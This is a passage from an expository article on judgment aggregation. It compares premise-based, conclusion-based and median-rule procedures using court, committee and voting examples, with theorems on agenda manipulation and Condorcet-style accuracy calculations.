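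List and Pettit concede that nothing marks out certain propositions as the natural premises. People bring different background assumptions to a question, and someone may be more confident in a compound claim than in any of its parts. Whether it makes sense to revise a premise therefore depends on what the members' beliefs are based on. In the contract case, the judges have no evidence about liability apart from their evidence about the act and the contract, so the vote on R gives them no independent reason to doubt P or Q. In other cases the conclusion has independent support, and a hiring committee that was deeply impressed by a candidate, for example, might reasonably doubt its checklist.

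Pettit thinks the retrial case may be like this. The court could treat the majority for a retrial as more compelling than its votes on the two grounds, and revise one of those votes. Or it could decide that there was only one premise, that either the trial used inadmissible evidence or the police forced a confession. Accepting the second suggestion means conceding the point at issue, because that premise is equivalent to the conclusion, so a vote on it is a vote on the verdict.

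Revision also doesn't settle which premise to reject. If the contract court keeps the verdict "not liable", it can reject either P or Q, and the votes don't favor either choice, since each premise passed by two to one. Either way, the court will publicly state something that two of its three judges believe is false. Pettit wanted outsiders to be able to hold a group to its premises, but they can't if the group can revise its premises after seeing what follows from them. Kornhauser and Sager proposed in 1993 that a court should vote on which procedure to use in the case before it and justify its choice. Pettit notes that the court could make even this decision by voting on premises, such as whether the usual procedure would produce a result the court ought to avoid. A court that has to defend its choice of procedure in this way is less free to choose the verdict first and the reasons afterwards.

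### When every member rejects the result

The premise-based procedure faces a harder problem with the employee-owned company that must decide whether to give up a pay rise for a safety guard. These are the votes in List and Pettit's version.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
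| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Pettit's 2001 paper uses the same company example with only the first two premises. In that version, employee 3 accepts both and so supports the sacrifice. When the employees must also judge whether the loss is bearable, no one supports it.

Under an "and" rule, this can't happen with two premises, because any two majorities share at least one member, who accepts the conclusion. With three or more premises, the company could prevent it by raising the quota, and the (k − 1)/k threshold works here too, where k is the number of premises. If all three premises pass with more than two thirds of the votes, at least one employee accepts all of them. Each premise in the table has exactly two thirds, so all three would fail and the employees would keep their pay rise.

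The same thing happens in reverse under an "or" rule. Three judges might all agree that their court has jurisdiction, each relying on a different one of three possible grounds. Each ground then loses the vote two to one, and the court turns away a case that all its judges think it should hear.

Pettit acknowledges that a group which collectivises reason may adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Some theorists think this is sometimes the right result. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) discusses an argument by the economist Klaus Nehring that a group shouldn't always defer to unanimous agreement on a compound proposition. The three employees agree that at least one premise is false, but each doubts a different one, and the other two think that doubt is mistaken. If the premises are separate questions that call for separate evidence, the unanimous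 verdict may be an accident of how the doubts are spread.

This is a reasonable view of a panel that reports findings to someone else. It is much less convincing when applied to the employees, who own the company, would pay for the guard, and all think they shouldn't buy it. The result also undermines Pettit's argument, because an outsider can find a majority for each reason the company gives but no employee who believes all of them.

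### Other premises, other verdicts

A group can often describe the same decision using different premises. In the contract case, let S be the proposition that P and Q are either both true or both false. The court can replace Q with S without losing information, because anyone who knows whether P and S are true can work out whether Q is. P and S are logically independent, and the defendant is liable if and only if both are true.

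| | P | Q | S: P and Q have the same truth value | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

If the court votes on P and S, P passes by two to one and S fails by two to one. Since P is true and S is false, Q must be false. The court therefore finds that the contract didn't forbid the act and that the defendant is not liable, although no judge has changed their mind. If the court votes on Q and S instead, Q passes and S fails, so the court concludes that the defendant never did the act.

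If the court votes on P and Q, its opinions match judge 1's on every issue. If it votes on P and S, they match judge 2's, and if it votes on Q and S, they match judge 3's. So whoever chooses the premises in this case chooses which judge's opinions the court adopts.

No real court would vote on S, and the law usually lists what a claimant has to prove. Other groups have less guidance on which premises to vote on. Cariani and colleagues take their example from 1991, when the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. One motion concerned the seat of parliament and another the seat of government, and the members also considered whether the two should stay together. If each institution must be in one city or the other, the answers to any two of these questions determine the third, and whether to keep the two together is as natural a premise as either of the others. Cariani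 and colleagues imagine a committee of three with the same pattern of opinions as the contract judges. If it votes on the two moves separately, it moves both to Berlin. If it votes on moving parliament and on keeping the two together, it moves only parliament.

They then ask which rules would be immune to such reframing. They assume that the members and the group have an opinion on every proposition built from certain atomic ones, so a complete opinion amounts to an answer to each atomic question. Reframing the decision relabels these opinions. A rule is *translation invariant* if relabelling the members' opinions relabels the group's opinion in the same way.

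With n members and at least log₂(n + 2) atomic propositions, such a rule must always adopt the complete opinion of one of the members. Suppose the group adopted an opinion W that nobody held. There are at least n + 2 possible opinions, so nobody held some other opinion X either. If we swap only the labels of W and X, no member's opinion changes, so the group must still adopt W. But translation invariance requires it to switch to X, which is a contradiction.

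The rule can otherwise depend only on which members agree completely with one another. If no two do, it has to pick a winner by name or seat number, which violates anonymity. So once there are enough atomic propositions, no anonymous rule is immune to reframing. Three are enough for a court of three judges, four for a court of nine, and seven for an assembly of 101.

The contract court, with three judges and two premises, falls just short of this bound, and a rule exists that is both anonymous and immune. Under this rule, the court adopts any combination of answers that at least two judges share. If all three differ, it adopts the one remaining combination. In the contract case, that means rejecting both P and Q, which no judge does, so the rule is not a very satisfactory solution.

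A better option is to let the group leave questions open. It could adopt the most popular complete opinion and, when several are tied, accept only what they have in common. This rule treats the members equally and doesn't depend on the framing, but in the contract case the three opinions are tied, so the court reaches no verdict. Cariani and colleagues think translation invariance matters when a group cannot settle on one way of framing its question, though they don't claim it is always desirable. The problem is therefore more serious for legislatures and committees than for courts.

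The choice of questions matters more when someone has an interest in the outcome. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. One member expects growth and inflation. Another expects neither, but thinks that growth would bring inflation. The third expects growth without inflation. A direct vote on inflation would fail by two to one, so the chair replaces it with votes on whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. Both pass by two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

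Dietrich shows that two conditions are central to preventing manipulation of this kind. One is independence, since without it an agenda setter could change the group's judgment on a proposition by adding or removing others. The other is *implicit consensus preservation*, under which the group's judgments must imply anything that every member's judgments imply, even if it isn't on the agenda. This is equivalent to requiring that the group always adopt some member's judgment set. If it adopted a set that no member held, it would deny something that every member's judgments imply, namely that at least one of their sets is correct.

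For groups of three or more that need complete and consistent judgments on every profile, Dietrich proves that on almost every agenda only dictatorships satisfy both conditions. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and *nested* ones, such as questions about whether prices will rise by at most 1 per cent, at most 2 per cent, and so on. The contract agenda is not one of them. Even the rule that accepts a proposition only when every judge does, and otherwise accepts its negation, fails the stronger test. In the contract case, it rejects both P and Q although all three judges accept "P or Q".

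### Dietrich and Mongin's theorem

Dietrich and Mongin use weaker conditions than implicit consensus preservation and independence for every proposition on the agenda. They require independence only for the premises, and ordinary unanimity preservation for both premises and conclusions. The group may therefore override a majority on the conclusion, but not a unanimous membership. The safety case shows that majority voting on the premises can violate even this unanimity condition. Dietrich and Mongin's theorem identifies the agendas on which every reasonable alternative fails as well.

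The answer depends on how the agenda connects the premises to one another, either directly or through the conclusion. The three conditions are versions of the agenda properties used in the earlier theorems, applied to the premises (the negation of a premise also counts as a premise).

- **(a)** Some minimally inconsistent set on the agenda contains at least three premises.
- **(b)** Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when one replaces an even number of its premises with their negations.
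- **(c)** A chain of inferences, of the kind found in totally blocked agendas, leads from every premise to every other and passes only through premises.

Suppose the group has at least three members, the rule must work for every profile, and all three conditions hold. If the group must reach a complete and consistent set of judgments, one member dictates its judgments on the premises. When the premises also settle everything else on the agenda, that member dictates the conclusion too. If the group may leave questions open but must accept whatever its judgments imply, the rule is an oligarchy on the premises. If any of the three conditions fails, other rules are available.

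Condition (c) means that the group must use the same standard for all the premises. Suppose that P entails Q when combined with some further propositions that every member accepts. The group must then accept those propositions too, so any set of members that can carry P can also carry Q. If such chains connect all the premises, the same sets of members carry each of them. Condition (b) then guarantees that a set that carries a premise still does so when more supporters join it.

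The safety case shows how condition (a) completes the argument. There, the three premises and "don't give up the pay rise" form a minimally inconsistent set. Suppose that A and B are winning sets of members but their overlap is not. Since the group must accept each premise or its negation, and the same sets are winning for both, the members outside the overlap form a winning set. Now suppose that the members in the overlap reject only the third premise, those in A but not B reject only the second, and those outside A reject only the first.

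- The supporters of the first premise are exactly A, so it passes.
- The supporters of the second include all of B, so it passes.
- The supporters of the third are everyone outside the overlap, so it passes.

The group accepts all three premises, but every member rejects the sacrifice, so the group must reject it too and contradicts itself. The overlap of two winning sets must therefore be a winning set too. As in the proof of Pauly and van Hees's theorem, the argument can be repeated until one person alone forms a winning set. With three employees and majority voting, the profile in this proof is the one in the safety case.

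The table applies the conditions to three agendas with an "and" rule, for groups that must reach complete and consistent judgments.

| Premises | (a) | (b) | (c) | Rules that satisfy both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q, with the legal doctrine agreed | no | yes | no | include majority voting on each premise (for odd groups) |
| Three premises, as in the safety case | yes | yes | no | dictatorships, and rules with unequal standards, such as a quota above two thirds |
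| P, Q and the legal doctrine itself | yes | yes | yes | only dictatorships |

In the safety case, (c) fails because no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes", which is also why the contract agenda isn't totally blocked. The company can therefore make its premises harder to accept than to reject, as the higher quota does. But it can't apply the same standard to every premise and its negation without a dictatorship. Dietrich and Mongin prove that for rules of that kind, (a) and (b) are enough to leave only dictatorships.

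The last row is the most troubling for courts. So far the judges have all accepted the legal doctrine, but judges often disagree about the law. Suppose that judge 1 accepts P and Q but rejects the doctrine that they make the defendant liable, and so would clear her. Judges 2 and 3 accept the doctrine, but one rejects P and the other rejects Q, so they would clear her too. P, Q and the doctrine each pass by two to one, so a court that votes on the premises finds the defendant liable, although all three judges would clear her. This example has the same structure as the safety case, with the doctrine as the third premise.

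The result in that row assumes that "R if and only if P and Q" means only that R has the same truth value as "P and Q" in the case at hand. Dietrich and Mongin prefer to read a legal doctrine as a stronger claim, such as one about what the law would require whatever the facts were. In several logics for such claims, denying a doctrine implies nothing about P or Q, which breaks the chains in (c) and allows rules other than dictatorship. But (a) and (b) still hold, so majority voting on the premises can still override a unanimous verdict. A court could instead leave the doctrine off its list of premises and adjust it to fit its other judgments, but then P and Q would no longer settle the verdict by themselves. Dietrich and Mongin observe that British and American common law depends on judges being able to revise doctrine in light of a case.

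## Voting on the conclusion, and rules that weigh all the votes together

When judges disagree about the legal doctrine as well as the facts, a vote on the premises can make a defendant liable even though every judge would clear her. A court that votes only on the verdict clears her unanimously, and it doesn't have to decide whether the doctrine counts as a premise.

### What a vote on the verdict leaves out

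Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on the conclusion and don't report their judgments on the premises. In the contract case, the court records only two votes against liability and one for it. It doesn't record that judges 2 and 3 have opposite reasons, or that most of the judges think the defendant did the act. The tally would be the same if judges 2 and 3 both thought that she never did it.

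So the court has a verdict but may have no view on the premises. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) leave the procedure out of their analysis in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* because its results are incomplete in this way. How much is missing depends on the connection rule. Under an "and" rule, a finding of liability implies both P and Q, and a majority of the judges accept each of them. But a court that clears the defendant knows only that at least one premise is false, not which. Under an "or" rule, a court that takes a case may be unable to name a ground for jurisdiction, while a court that turns a case away has rejected every ground.

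### The case for counting only verdicts

When members vote on the conclusion, the group's verdict always matches what most of them concluded, so it can never contradict a unanimous membership, as the premise-based vote on the safety guard did. Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2009), in *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation*, give a similar legal example from Klaus Nehring. A defendant owes damages if and only if he had a duty of care, he was negligent, and his negligence caused the harm, and each of three judges rejects a different element. All three judges therefore conclude that he owes nothing, and a vote on the verdict clears him, but a vote on the premises would make him pay because two of the three judges accept each element.

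A vote on the verdict also doesn't require the members to agree on a list of premises. The contract court reached different verdicts depending on whether it voted on P and Q or on P and S, but a direct vote on R gives the same result however the judges divide up the question. Pigozzi and colleagues add that in many decisions the conclusion matters more than the reasons. A university department may care more about which lecturer it hires than about why it chose her.

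They also argue that the procedure gives members no incentive to misreport their views. When there are only two possible verdicts and the majority decides, a member who wants one of them can do no better than vote for it. In a premise-based court, by contrast, judge 2 could get the defendant cleared by pretending to doubt that she did the act.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) gives a broader argument for deciding cases without settling the reasons. He describes how people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two members of a hospital ethics committee may agree that a doctor must not lie to a patient, one because lies do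 harm and the other because they disrespect the patient. The committee can rule on the case without deciding which of them is right.

Sunstein (1996), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, asks how law is possible among people who disagree sharply about basic values. Much of his answer is that they can still agree about particular cases. He thinks such agreements make a society more stable and let people show one another respect. They also make losing easier to accept, because a member who loses a vote on one case hasn't heard the group reject her deepest convictions.

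John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is a related idea. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics and secular humanists, who can accept the same abstract constitutional principles for different reasons. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech allows people to write a constitution together, and that they can live under one by agreeing on particular doctrines and practices.

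Sunstein's argument only partly supports the conclusion-based procedure. His judges still give a reason, though a modest one. The ethics committee could vote on the premise that the doctor must not lie, leaving out only the moral theory behind it. Judges 2 and 3 in the contract case don't agree even at this low level, since one thinks the defendant did the act and the other thinks she didn't. The argument therefore mainly supports keeping a group's stated reasons shallow. It favours a vote on the verdict alone only when members share no premises at any level, as when each member of a council opposes a project on unrelated grounds.

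### The next case

Pettit objected that a group that votes only on its conclusion cannot tell the losing party what he failed to prove. The lack of a group judgment on the premises also causes trouble when the group has to decide related cases. Suppose the contract court clears the defendant by two to one and then hears two more claims.

- The defendant's business partner, bound by the same contract, admits doing the same act. The judges disagree only about Q, which judges 1 and 3 accept, so the partner is liable.
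- Someone else sues the original defendant over the original act, under a different contract that plainly forbade it. The judges disagree only about P, which judges 1 and 2 accept, so she is liable.

The verdict against the partner implies that the first contract forbade the act, and the second verdict on the defendant implies that she did it. Yet the court has cleared her of breaching the first contract by doing it. Voting on conclusions has only delayed the inconsistency, even though each verdict had a majority and no judge changed their mind or misapplied the law.

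The court could let its earlier verdicts bind it, but then the order of the cases matters. If the two later claims had come first, the court would have had to find the defendant liable in the original case too. Pigozzi and colleagues acknowledge this *path dependence* as a known weakness of the conclusion-based procedure. It is a serious problem for a court whose verdicts serve as precedents, though it matters little to a committee that makes a single appointment.

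### Adding reasons afterwards

Pigozzi and colleagues propose a way to keep the majority's verdict and still give reasons for it. Members submit their judgments on the premises and the conclusion at the same time. The group first decides the conclusion by majority. It then looks at every combination of premises that would support this verdict and adopts the one with the fewest disagreements with the members' judgments on the premises.

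*A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) gives an example of how this works under the "and" rule. Its percentages correspond to a group of 20, in which six accept both premises, eight accept only P, five accept only Q, and one accepts neither. P passes by 14 to 6, Q passes by 11 to 9, and R fails by 14 to 6. To support its verdict, the group must reject at least one premise. Accepting P and rejecting Q means disagreeing with six members about P and eleven about Q, or 17 disagreements in total. Accepting Q and rejecting P gives 23, and rejecting both gives 25. The group therefore explains its verdict by rejecting Q, the premise with the narrower majority.

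The procedure counts everyone's premises, including those of members who lost the vote on the verdict. In another of Pigozzi and colleagues' examples, three doctors must rule out an illness before they treat a patient. The patient is free of the illness if he has all three of certain other conditions, none of them, or only the third. Doctor A thinks he has all three, doctor B none, and doctor C only the first two. So A and B conclude he is free of the illness, and C concludes he probably has it.

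Of the three combinations that support the majority's verdict, "all three conditions" has four disagreements with the doctors, "none" has five and "only the third" has six, so the panel reports that the patient has all three conditions. If it had counted only the premises of A and B, the three combinations would have tied with three disagreements each. Doctor C's premises therefore decide which reasons the panel gives, even though she rejects the verdict. Pigozzi and colleagues defend counting the losing side's premises because more independent judgments are more likely to be right, and because including the losers gives the decision a broader democratic basis. They accept that in some situations only the winners' reasons should count. A court explaining its majority's ruling seems to be one of these situations.

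The added reasons need careful handling, because at least one can be a claim that most members reject. Two of the three doctors think the patient doesn't have the third condition. If the panel later chooses a treatment on the assumption that he does, it will be relying on a claim it adopted only to fit its verdict.

The procedure can also produce ties. In the contract case, rejecting P and rejecting Q are equally good explanations, so the court can say only that exactly one of the premises is true. Pigozzi and colleagues consider breaking ties at random or by a further vote, but they think a random choice is undesirable when later decisions may depend on the premises.

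Under a plain "and" or "or" rule, the procedure keeps any premise that all the members accept. Under other rules, it may reject one. Pigozzi and colleagues construct a case with three people and thirteen premises. All three people accept the thirteenth premise, and each also accepts four of the other twelve, with no overlap. The conclusion holds if the true premises are exactly those on one person's list, or if all thirteen are false, so all three people accept it. Adopting any one person's list disagrees with 16 of the members' votes on the premises, but rejecting all thirteen premises disagrees with only 15, so the group rejects a premise that everyone accepts. The group can prevent this by considering only combinations that keep the unanimous premises.

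Honesty about the premises isn't fully guaranteed either. Pigozzi and colleagues prove that voters can't get all their judgments on the premises adopted by submitting false ones that support the same conclusion, but a voter can sometimes get a single favoured judgment adopted this way. Suppose three of seven judges accept both premises, two accept only P, one accepts only Q and one accepts neither. The court rejects R and explains this by rejecting Q. If the last judge cares most about denying P, she can pretend to accept Q. P and Q then have five votes each, and rejecting P becomes an equally good explanation.

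### Choosing the smallest total disagreement

The group can also apply this measure to the premises and the conclusion together, without giving either priority. Endriss and colleagues credit Gabriella Pigozzi with proposing the first rule of this kind in 2006. She borrowed the idea from *belief merging*, a field of computer science that studies how to combine conflicting sources, such as databases, into a consistent whole. The rule has four steps.

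1. List every judgment set that a consistent person could hold.
2. For each set, count the propositions on which it differs from each member's judgments. This count is called the *Hamming distance*.
3. Add up the distances to all the members.
4. Adopt the set with the smallest total.

Theorists call this the *median rule*, or the *Kemeny rule* after a similar method that John Kemeny proposed in 1959 for combining rankings. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016) also defines it as choosing the consistent judgment set with the most total support across its propositions. The two definitions are equivalent because each member either agrees or disagrees with each judgment in a set, so the set with the fewest disagreements also has the most agreements.

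The table applies the rule to three groups under "R if and only if P and Q". The first is the contract court. In the second, three of the seven members accept both premises, two accept only P and two accept only Q. In the third, one of the five members accepts both, two accept only P and two accept only Q. In all three groups, most members accept P, most accept Q and most reject R.

| Group's judgments | Three judges | Seven people | Five people |
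|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | **4** | **8** | 8 |
| P, not-Q, not-R | **4** | 10 | **6** |
| not-P, Q, not-R | **4** | 10 | **6** |
| not-P, not-Q, not-R | 5 | 13 | 7 |

For the group of seven, "P, Q, R" matches the views of the three members who accept both premises and differs from each of the other four on one premise and the verdict, for a total of 8. Every other set totals at least 10, so the group accepts R, as it would under the premise-based procedure. In the group of five, the same set differs from four members on two propositions each, again for a total of 8, but "P, not-Q, not-R" and "not-P, Q, not-R" total only 6 each. The group therefore rejects R, as it would under the conclusion-based procedure, but the tie between those two sets leaves open which premise is false. In the contract court, three sets tie at 4 and there is no verdict.

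The median rule adopts the majority judgments if they are consistent. Otherwise it has to overturn a majority, and in these examples it overturns the narrowest one. The seven people accept each premise by five to two but reject R by only four to three, so the rule overturns the vote on R. The five people accept each premise by three to two but reject R by four to one, so the rule overturns the vote on one of the premises. In the contract court, every majority is two to one, so none is the narrowest.

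Leaving ties aside, the three procedures apply the following tests for accepting R under this "and" rule.

- **Premise-based:** the members who accept P outnumber those who reject it, and the members who accept Q outnumber those who reject it.
- **Median rule:** the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P, and also outnumber those who reject Q.
- **Conclusion-based:** the members who accept both premises outnumber everyone else.

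Each test is harder to pass than the one before it, so the median rule is a compromise between the two older procedures. In Nehring's negligence case, it follows the judges' unanimous verdict and clears the defendant. Ordering damages would differ from each judge on one element and on the verdict, for a total of 6 disagreements. Clearing the defendant for any one judge's reasons gives a total of 4.

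Camps and colleagues have a different method that also takes all the votes into account. If a set of propositions implies another proposition, that proposition gets at least as much support as the least supported member of the set. In their example with 20 people, P has 14 supporters and Q has 11, and together they imply R, so support for R rises from 6 to 11. Likewise, P and not-R have 14 supporters each and together imply not-Q, so support for not-Q rises from 9 to 14. After all such adjustments, the group accepts P and rejects both Q and R, which is also the median rule's result. In the contract case, every proposition and its negation end up with support from two thirds of the court, so the method leaves everything undecided.

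### What these rules give up

*Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) lists completeness, consistency and anonymity among the properties of the Kemeny rule. The theorems on judgment aggregation imply that a rule with these properties must lack some other one, and the Kemeny rule lacks independence. In the group of seven, R loses by four votes to three, but the group accepts it under the Kemeny rule. If the four opponents had all rejected both premises, the vote on R would have been the same, but the group would have rejected it.

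This makes the rule open to misreporting. One member who accepts only P, and so opposes R, could pretend to reject both premises. The totals for "P, Q, R" and "not-P, Q, not-R" would then both be 9, and a clear verdict would become a tie.

Ties are a problem even when everyone is honest. A group can break ties by ranking the possible judgment sets in advance. The contract court might give priority to sets that clear the defendant, which makes sense if the claimant has to prove the case. It would still need a reason to choose between rejecting P and rejecting Q. Some ties disappear when more people vote. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) shows that the median rule satisfies *reinforcement*: if two separate groups have any winning sets in common, exactly those sets win when the groups combine. When the three judges join the five people, rejecting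 R wins by 10 to 12.

Instead of adding up the disagreements, a group could minimise its largest disagreement with any one member, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to egalitarianism. This rule ignores how many people hold each opinion, so it produces a three-way tie in all three groups in the table.

The median rule also doesn't always respect unanimity. In the case with thirteen premises, two judgment sets tie with totals of 15. One rejects the premise that everyone accepts, and the other rejects the conclusion that everyone accepts.

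New information raises another difficulty. In the group of 20, the median rule accepts P and rejects Q and R. Suppose new evidence convinces every member of P. The group already accepted P, so if it updates its own judgments without voting again, it still rejects R. But the five members who accepted only Q now accept both premises, so if the members vote again, R passes by 11 to 9. A premise-based group would have accepted R both before and after the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 2024 work in which Dietrich and List study when a rule gives the same result whether the updating or the vote comes first, and prove an impossibility theorem.

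Finally, the median rule can be very hard to compute. A group with 20 independent premises has more than a million consistent judgment sets to compare. Endriss and colleagues prove that in the worst case, finding the winner is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, for which no one knows an efficient method. The premise-based procedure only requires counting the votes on each premise and checking what follows. This difference hardly matters for a court with two or three premises, but it matters for software that combines many connected claims. Grandi has suggested a shortcut, the *average-voter rule*, which compares only the judgment sets that members submitted.

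### Which propositions to count

The median rule treats P, Q and R alike, but someone still has to choose which propositions to count. If the group of five counts only disagreements about P and Q, accepting both premises gives a total of 4 disagreements and accepting just one gives 5, so the group accepts R. When R counted too, the group rejected it, because rejecting R gave a total of 6 and accepting it gave 8. When a group counts only independent premises, the median rule is the same as a majority vote on each premise.

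Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins argued in 2012 that counting R as well is double counting. If two judges both accept Q but disagree about P, they must also disagree about R, so the Hamming distance between them is 2 even though they have only one real disagreement. Duddy and Piggins would instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to turn one judgment set into the other. On the contract agenda, this is the number of premises on which two judges differ, so removing the double counting brings back the premise-based procedure. Their objection is convincing when members derive R entirely from P and Q, but weaker when they have separate evidence for the conclusion, as a hiring committee may after meeting a candidate.

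Even a group that counts only premises has to choose which ones. The group of seven accepts R if it counts P, Q and R, or only P and Q. But it rejects R if it counts P and S, where S is the proposition that P and Q are either both true or both false. Accepting P and rejecting S then has a total of 5, which is lower than the total of 6 for accepting both.

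## How often the procedures disagree, and which is right more often

Every example so far uses a profile chosen because the two procedures disagree on it. How much a group should care which procedure it uses depends on how often such profiles arise and which verdict is more likely to be true when they do.

### How often the votes conflict

List assumes that members form their judgments independently and that the probability of holding each of the four consistent judgment sets is the same for every member. In a group of three, the two procedures disagree only when one member accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. If the four sets are equally likely, so are the 4³ = 64 ways to assign them to three people, and 3! = 6 of these fit the pattern. The probability of disagreement is therefore 6/64, or about 0.0938.

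The same figure follows from a formula that also works for larger groups. Under an "and" rule, R can pass only if both premises pass, so:

probability of a conflict = probability that both premises pass − probability that R passes

When the four judgment sets are equally likely, each member in effect tosses a fair coin for each premise, and a group with an odd number of members passes both premises a quarter of the time. A group of three passes both premises in 16 of the 64 cases but passes R in a direct vote in only 10 of those, so the procedures disagree with probability 6/64. In a large group, a direct vote almost never passes R, so the probability of disagreement tends to 0.25, the figure given earlier for coin-toss votes.

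The table gives some of List's figures. Each column heading lists the probabilities that a member accepts both premises, only P, only Q, and neither.

| Members | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0938 | 0.0975 | 0.1125 | 0.1320 | 0.2156 |
| 11 | 0.2157 | 0.2365 | 0.3211 | 0.2990 | 0.6188 |
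| 31 | 0.2487 | 0.2946 | 0.4979 | 0.2842 | 0.9104 |
| 101 | 0.2500 | 0.3362 | 0.7113 | 0.1562 | 0.9989 |
| 1,001 | 0.2500 | 0.5426 | 0.9985 | 0.0008 | 1.0000 |

As a group grows, the share of members who hold each judgment set approaches the probability of that set. A large group will therefore almost certainly have a conflict if each member is more than 50 per cent likely to accept P, more than 50 per cent likely to accept Q, and less than 50 per cent likely to accept both. In the third column, about 55 per cent of a large group's members will accept each premise and about 30 per cent will accept both, so the probability of a conflict tends to 1. In the fourth column, about 75 per cent will accept each premise and about 55 per cent will accept both, so the probability tends to 0. This probability rises at first because in a group of 11, the supporters of R often fall just short of a majority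 by chance.

The probabilities assumed in the first two columns differ by at most one percentage point, yet as the group grows, the probability of a conflict tends to 0.25 in the first and to 1 in the second. The second rises slowly, reaching only 0.54 at 1,001 members. These limits are a poor guide to courts. With three judges, the probability of a conflict in this model can't exceed 2/9, or about 22 per cent, which it reaches when nobody rejects both premises and the other three judgment sets are equally likely.

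Suppose every combination of the four probabilities is equally likely. By symmetry, P and Q both have expected majorities in a quarter of the combinations. The probability of accepting both exceeds one half in only (1/2)³, or an eighth, of all combinations. In the other half of that quarter, an eighth of all combinations, a large group is almost sure to have a conflict.

Liu and Xia's *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) drops List's unrealistic assumption that all voters have the same probabilities. In their model, an imaginary adversary chooses each voter's probabilities from a permitted range to make a conflict as likely as possible, and the voters then form their judgments independently. Their theorem covers any number of premises, any connection rule and any quotas, provided that every voter has some chance of holding each judgment set.

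As the number of voters n grows, the highest probability of conflict the adversary can achieve is always zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some positive level. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n only when the conclusion depends on a single premise. An example of exponential decline is an "and" rule with two premises, where every voter has either a 64 or a 70 per cent chance of accepting both and the other three judgment sets are equally likely. Conflicts then become exponentially rare however the adversary mixes the two kinds of voter. The theorem also settles cases that List left open, including the one where all judgment sets are equally likely. In that case, under an "and" rule with k premises, the probability of a conflict tends to 1/2ᵏ.

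### Which verdict is more likely to be true

We can compare the procedures' accuracy only if we assume that the question has a correct answer, as Condorcet did in his jury theorem of 1785. According to the theorem, if an odd number of people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its probability of being right approaches one as the group grows.

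Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, apply this theorem to a university department voting on tenure, which a candidate deserves if and only if she is good enough at both teaching and research. The contract court has the same structure, and for a court their assumptions are these:

- The number of judges is odd.
- Every judge has the same competence p, between 0.5 and 1, on both premises, whether the premise is true or false.
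- Whether a judge is right about one premise is independent of whether she is right about the other, and of whether her colleagues are right about either.
- Before anyone votes, each premise has the same probability q of being true, independently of the other.

M(x) is the probability that a majority is right when each member has probability x of being right. In a group of n, M(x) is the sum of C(n, k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. With three judges, M(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

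A premise-based court is right about each premise with probability m = M(p). If both premises are true, it must get both right to reach the correct verdict, which it does with probability m². If only one is true, it goes wrong only by accepting both, which it does with probability m(1 − m). If neither is true, it goes wrong only by misjudging both. For a conclusion-based court, the same reasoning applies to each judge, with p in place of m, and the court then adopts the majority's verdict.

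| True premises | Premise-based court is right | Conclusion-based court is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | m² | M(p²) |
| One | 1 − m(1 − m) | M(1 − p(1 − p)) |
| Neither | 1 − (1 − m)² | M(1 − (1 − p)²) |

With three judges of competence 0.7, the majority is right on each premise with probability m = 3(0.49) − 2(0.343) = 0.784, so the premise-based court correctly finds liability with probability 0.784² = 0.615. A single judge votes for liability with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so the conclusion-based court finds it with probability 3(0.49²) − 2(0.49³) = 0.485. The same calculation gives the other entries.

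| True premises | Premise-based, 3 judges | Conclusion-based, 3 judges | Premise-based, 101 judges | Conclusion-based, 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.615 | 0.485 | over 0.999 | 0.420 |
| One | 0.831 | 0.886 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Neither | 0.953 | 0.977 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Average (q = 0.5) | 0.807 | 0.809 | over 0.999 | 0.855 |

The last row weights the four possible states of the world equally, so the "one" row counts twice, once for each premise. With three judges, the two procedures are almost equally accurate. With 101 judges, the premise-based court almost never errs, while the conclusion-based court clears most defendants who are in fact liable.

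The gap in each row equals the probability that the two procedures conflict, since they give the same verdict on every other profile. For three judges, that probability is 0.130 when both premises are true, 0.056 when only one is, and 0.024 when neither is. The premise-based court is more likely to be right by this amount in the first row and less likely to be right by this amount in the others.

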